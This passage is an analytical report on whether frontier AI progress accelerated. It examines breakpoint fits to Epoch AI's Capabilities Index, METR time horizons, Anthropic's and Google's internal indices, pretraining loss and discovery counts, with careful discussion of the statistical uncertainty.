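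The index uses an arbitrary scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the size of a slope isn't meaningful by itself, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

### The 2024 break in the index

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021. Of 149 models, 17 set a record when they came out. Epoch AI fitted two joined line segments to these 17, tried 5,000 break dates, and got the best fit with a break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

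At 5 points per doubling, those rates correspond to doubling times of 7.2 and 3.9 months, which almost exactly match the two disputed figures for METR's chart. The match must be partly luck, because the conversion is rough and the 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

BIC fell from 50.4 for a single line to 47.0 for two segments, with the break date counted as a parameter. Epoch AI converts this difference to a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the data are 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one. That would move someone from odds of 4 to 1 against a break to about 1.4 to 1 in favour. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 models, BIC preferred the break about 80% of the time. This evidence for a break is moderate, and it doesn't show how often the same search would find a break in a steady but noisy trend.

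The earlier pace is the weakest part of the estimate. Only six of the 17 models came out before the break, and four of those six came out within 14 weeks of each other:

| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 (82–110) |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 (89–116) |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110.0 (94–127) |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 (104–122) |
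| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 (115–133) |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 (118–131) |

The record rose by 10 points a year from Gopher to Claude 3 Opus, but by 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. The speed-up could therefore be about 1.5-fold if the series starts with Gopher, or almost fourfold if it starts with GPT-3.5, released 14 weeks later. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for three-quarters of the squared error in the fitted trend.

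Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, though it says leaving them out does not change its conclusions much. But without them, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are the only leading models before the break, and their scores differ by less than a point. The case for a speed-up then depends on whether so little progress in a year was typical of the earlier pace.

Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with a 1.95-fold speed-up. The ECI is based on their method and uses largely the same data, so the two results count as one piece of evidence.

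### Six months between two dates

Epoch AI dates the break in METR's series to October 2024, six months after the break in the ECI, and finds a smaller speed-up of 40%. If 5 ECI points always equalled one doubling, the two series should have sped up by the same proportion. The difference is within the error, since a 40% speed-up is a factor of 1.4, which is inside the ECI's interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

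The gap in dates is also weak evidence that the two series sped up at different times. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI break spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's break in October 2024 falls just outside that interval, but its date is uncertain too. The LessWrong analysis of METR's record-setting models put the break in late April 2024, so two estimates from METR's data alone differ by as much as Epoch AI's estimates for the two series.

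Between April and October 2024, only four models set a record on the ECI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-mini. Moving the break by six months only moves those four from one segment to the other. With so few models, neither series is enough to tell whether the change came before or after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September.

### How much the two series overlap

Epoch AI published the ECI scores alongside METR's horizons from the first suite, and 26 models appear in both lists. For these models, the ECI explains 89% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 4.8 ECI points.

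A high R² is not surprising, because any two quantities that rise over time will be strongly correlated. It matters more whether a model above the trend on one measure is also above it on the other. Subtracting a straight line in release date from each series still leaves a correlation of about 0.8 between the residuals, both for all 26 models and for the 11 that set records on METR's chart.

Some of that correlation reflects real differences in capability rather than shared error. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, for example, is far below both lines because it was behind the frontier. A real speed-up would also bend both series away from their straight lines in the same way. The ECI therefore adds more than the 0.1 of an independent estimate implied by a correlation of 0.8, but clearly less than a full independent estimate.

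The ECI can help test some explanations for the apparent speed-up but not others. METR's long tasks might be unusually easy for their listed lengths, or its human times might be wrong, but neither problem would affect the ECI. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, however, the record would stall in 2023 and then appear to speed up on any good measure. Both series show that stall, so the ECI can't be used to determine whether it was chance. A shared cause is also possible if the newer benchmarks in the ECI separate strong models more sharply than the older ones.

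### The change to a Bayesian index

Epoch AI made all these estimates of the 2024 break before November 2026, when it changed how it calculates the index. The new version uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for every capability and difficulty. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new uncertainty estimates are better justified.

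The new method could change the size and date of the break, but it is unlikely to remove it. The index still fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models came out less than 14 months apart, so the index rises by 17.7 points a year between them by definition. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, from before the method changed, GPT-4 is at 126.2, so the index rose by only 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two rates would be equal if GPT-4 were at about 107.5. Even if GPT-4 were at 120.8, the bottom of its 90% interval, the earlier rate would be less than half the later one.

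This calculation uses only three models and starts at GPT-4, so it can't show whether the pace before GPT-4 was as fast as the pace after 2024. New scores for the 2021 and 2022 models could still change that comparison a lot.

The new index also has a weakness, which Tim H (2026) describes in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*: its results depend on how Epoch AI handles perfect scores. The formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark as sharp as ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 22 points above. The model's results on other benchmarks limit the effect on its final score. The strongest recent models get the most perfect scores, so this choice probably matters more for claims about 2026 than for the 2024 break.

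### Time horizons on other benchmarks

METR's July 2025 study of other domains found exponential growth in most of them. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found an even faster trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where the horizon doubled in under three months. These results do not confirm that the pace increased over time, because a doubling time of three months on one benchmark and seven on another shows only that the benchmarks differ.

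To detect a change, an analyst needs results on the same benchmark from well before and well after it. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after the suspected break in the ECI, so the benchmark has little data from earlier models. Most benchmarks have a similar problem, because tests that can measure today's models were too hard for models in 2022, and tests from 2022 are now too easy.

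A solution can also pass SWE-bench Verified without being good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions from recent agents. The true horizon is therefore shorter than the measured one, but the measured pace is wrong only if the share of rejected solutions has changed.

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison had enough earlier data to find a speed-up in mathematics, though not in WeirdML. But the mathematics index is not fully independent, because it includes some of the benchmarks Epoch AI publishes scores for, and it too covers mostly the same models.

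### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's own index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was well above the trend on this index. The size of the speed-up depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the break:

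| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 times |

When the break is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it. The new segment can then pass exactly through that score, leaving no scatter from which to estimate an error. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put the jump at about six months of progress in two months, but stressed that it was a single data point and might be a fluke. Anthropic said it did not know whether the trend would continue. Nine days later it announced Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model, which was back on the old trend line.

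Todd also cites an outside estimate that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 159.5 by then, with a 90% range from about 157 to 164, so 161 would be unremarkable. As a reader pointed out, the estimate is just Anthropic's data converted to the public scale. It therefore isn't a second measurement, though it does show how Mythos Preview compares with other companies' models.

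Todd had also heard that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. If so, the mistake stretched the scale by a constant factor, which would exaggerate the distance between any two models but could not create a bend in the trend.

### Anthropic's models since October 2025

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, covers a longer period and more models. METR had access to scores for both released and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

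That interval assumes METR's main method of analysis. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1, almost no change, to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. To explain the gap, METR considered that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

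The estimate is not independent of the Mythos Preview result, because it uses the same index and Mythos Preview came out during the faster period. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about them.

Public ECI scores allow a rough check. The table below divides the record at October 2025, as METR did, and compares the average pace before and after. The scores up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's September data. The latest scores come from *The Epoch Brief*, where Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the score for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the score for Gemini 4 Argon.

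| | First model | Best by October 2025 | Latest model | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 126.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.9 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 12.9 | 24.4 | 1.9 |
| All developers | Claude 3 Opus, 126.5 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 1.5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 145.8 | Gemini 4 Argon, 166 | 17.6 | about 15 | 0.8 |

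The ratios for Anthropic and for all developers are close to METR's 1.9 and 1.4, even though the benchmarks are mostly different. But each row uses only three models, and the first two rows end on a record that was only days old. Just before Fable 5.2 came out, the highest score was 169. If Anthropic's best model was at about that level, Anthropic's ratio just before the release would have been 1.5 instead of 1.9. Fable 5.2's score also comes from the Bayesian version of the index, unlike the scores it is compared with.

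A fit to more models shows how uncertain the recent pace is. In the September data, five Anthropic models between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 each set a new company high. A line fitted to their scores rises by 18.5 points a year, 1.4 times the rate for the seven record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5. But the 95% interval for the recent rate runs from about 4 to 33 points a year, so until the summer of 2026 the public scores were consistent with both a doubled pace and an unchanged one.

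Fable 5.2 strengthens the case, though not decisively. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, extended to November, predicted that the next record would be 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range, about five months ahead of the line. If the pace had not changed, a record would score above the range about one time in 20. A second model about as far above the line would be much stronger evidence.

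Anthropic's pace also overstates the change at the frontier because the company started behind. In October 2025, its best model was 3.4 points below GPT-5 Pro, so the first 3.4 of the 27 points it gained over the next 13 months only closed that gap.

### Google's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had kept rising steadily. Outsiders can't easily check a company's own index, but the public scores show a similar trend. Google's best public score rose by about 15 points a year after mid-2025, slightly less than before. If Gemini 4 Argon came out a month or two earlier than assumed, the rate would be about 16 points a year.

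This does not contradict the estimate for Anthropic, because companies can progress at different rates and a frontier trend follows whichever company is ahead. But it is evidence against the idea that every leading developer sped up at once. Google's progress was also very uneven between February and October 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 in February, only 1.5 points above Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 4 Argon scored more than 11 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. An analyst who looked only at 2026 might easily report an acceleration at Google too.

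### Pretraining loss and discoveries

In the fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. This evidence is more independent because pretraining loss doesn't depend on estimates of benchmark difficulty or human task times, so it doesn't share the errors those estimates introduce into the ECI and METR's horizons.

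The later period is less than ten months long, the data come from one company, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because it uses OpenAI's private code. The loss is also a poor guide to overall capability. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's ECI score rose by about 20 points while the pretraining loss hardly changed. The loss therefore shows no sign of the 2024 speed-up, and a sevenfold change in 2026 does not mean that capability is growing seven times as fast. The sevenfold change is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining changed, but much weaker evidence about the pace of progress on METR's chart.

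In a study that METR published in August 2026, Cunningham and Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had made discoveries more frequent. Such records can go back many years before the first capable models, so they provide a much longer baseline than any AI benchmark does.

Counts vary by chance even when the underlying rate is constant. Suppose a field makes 20 discoveries in a year, and discoveries occur at random times. If a long record shows that the usual rate is 10 a year, a count of 20 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the only comparison is one earlier year with 10 discoveries, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

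Steady progress in capability can also produce a sudden burst of discoveries. If a problem requires a certain level of ability, no model will solve it until one reaches that level, and then several may solve it and similar problems within months. The number of discoveries also depends on how many people are using AI to search for flaws or attempt proofs. Discovery records therefore show what AI has changed in a field better than they show when a capability trend changed pace.
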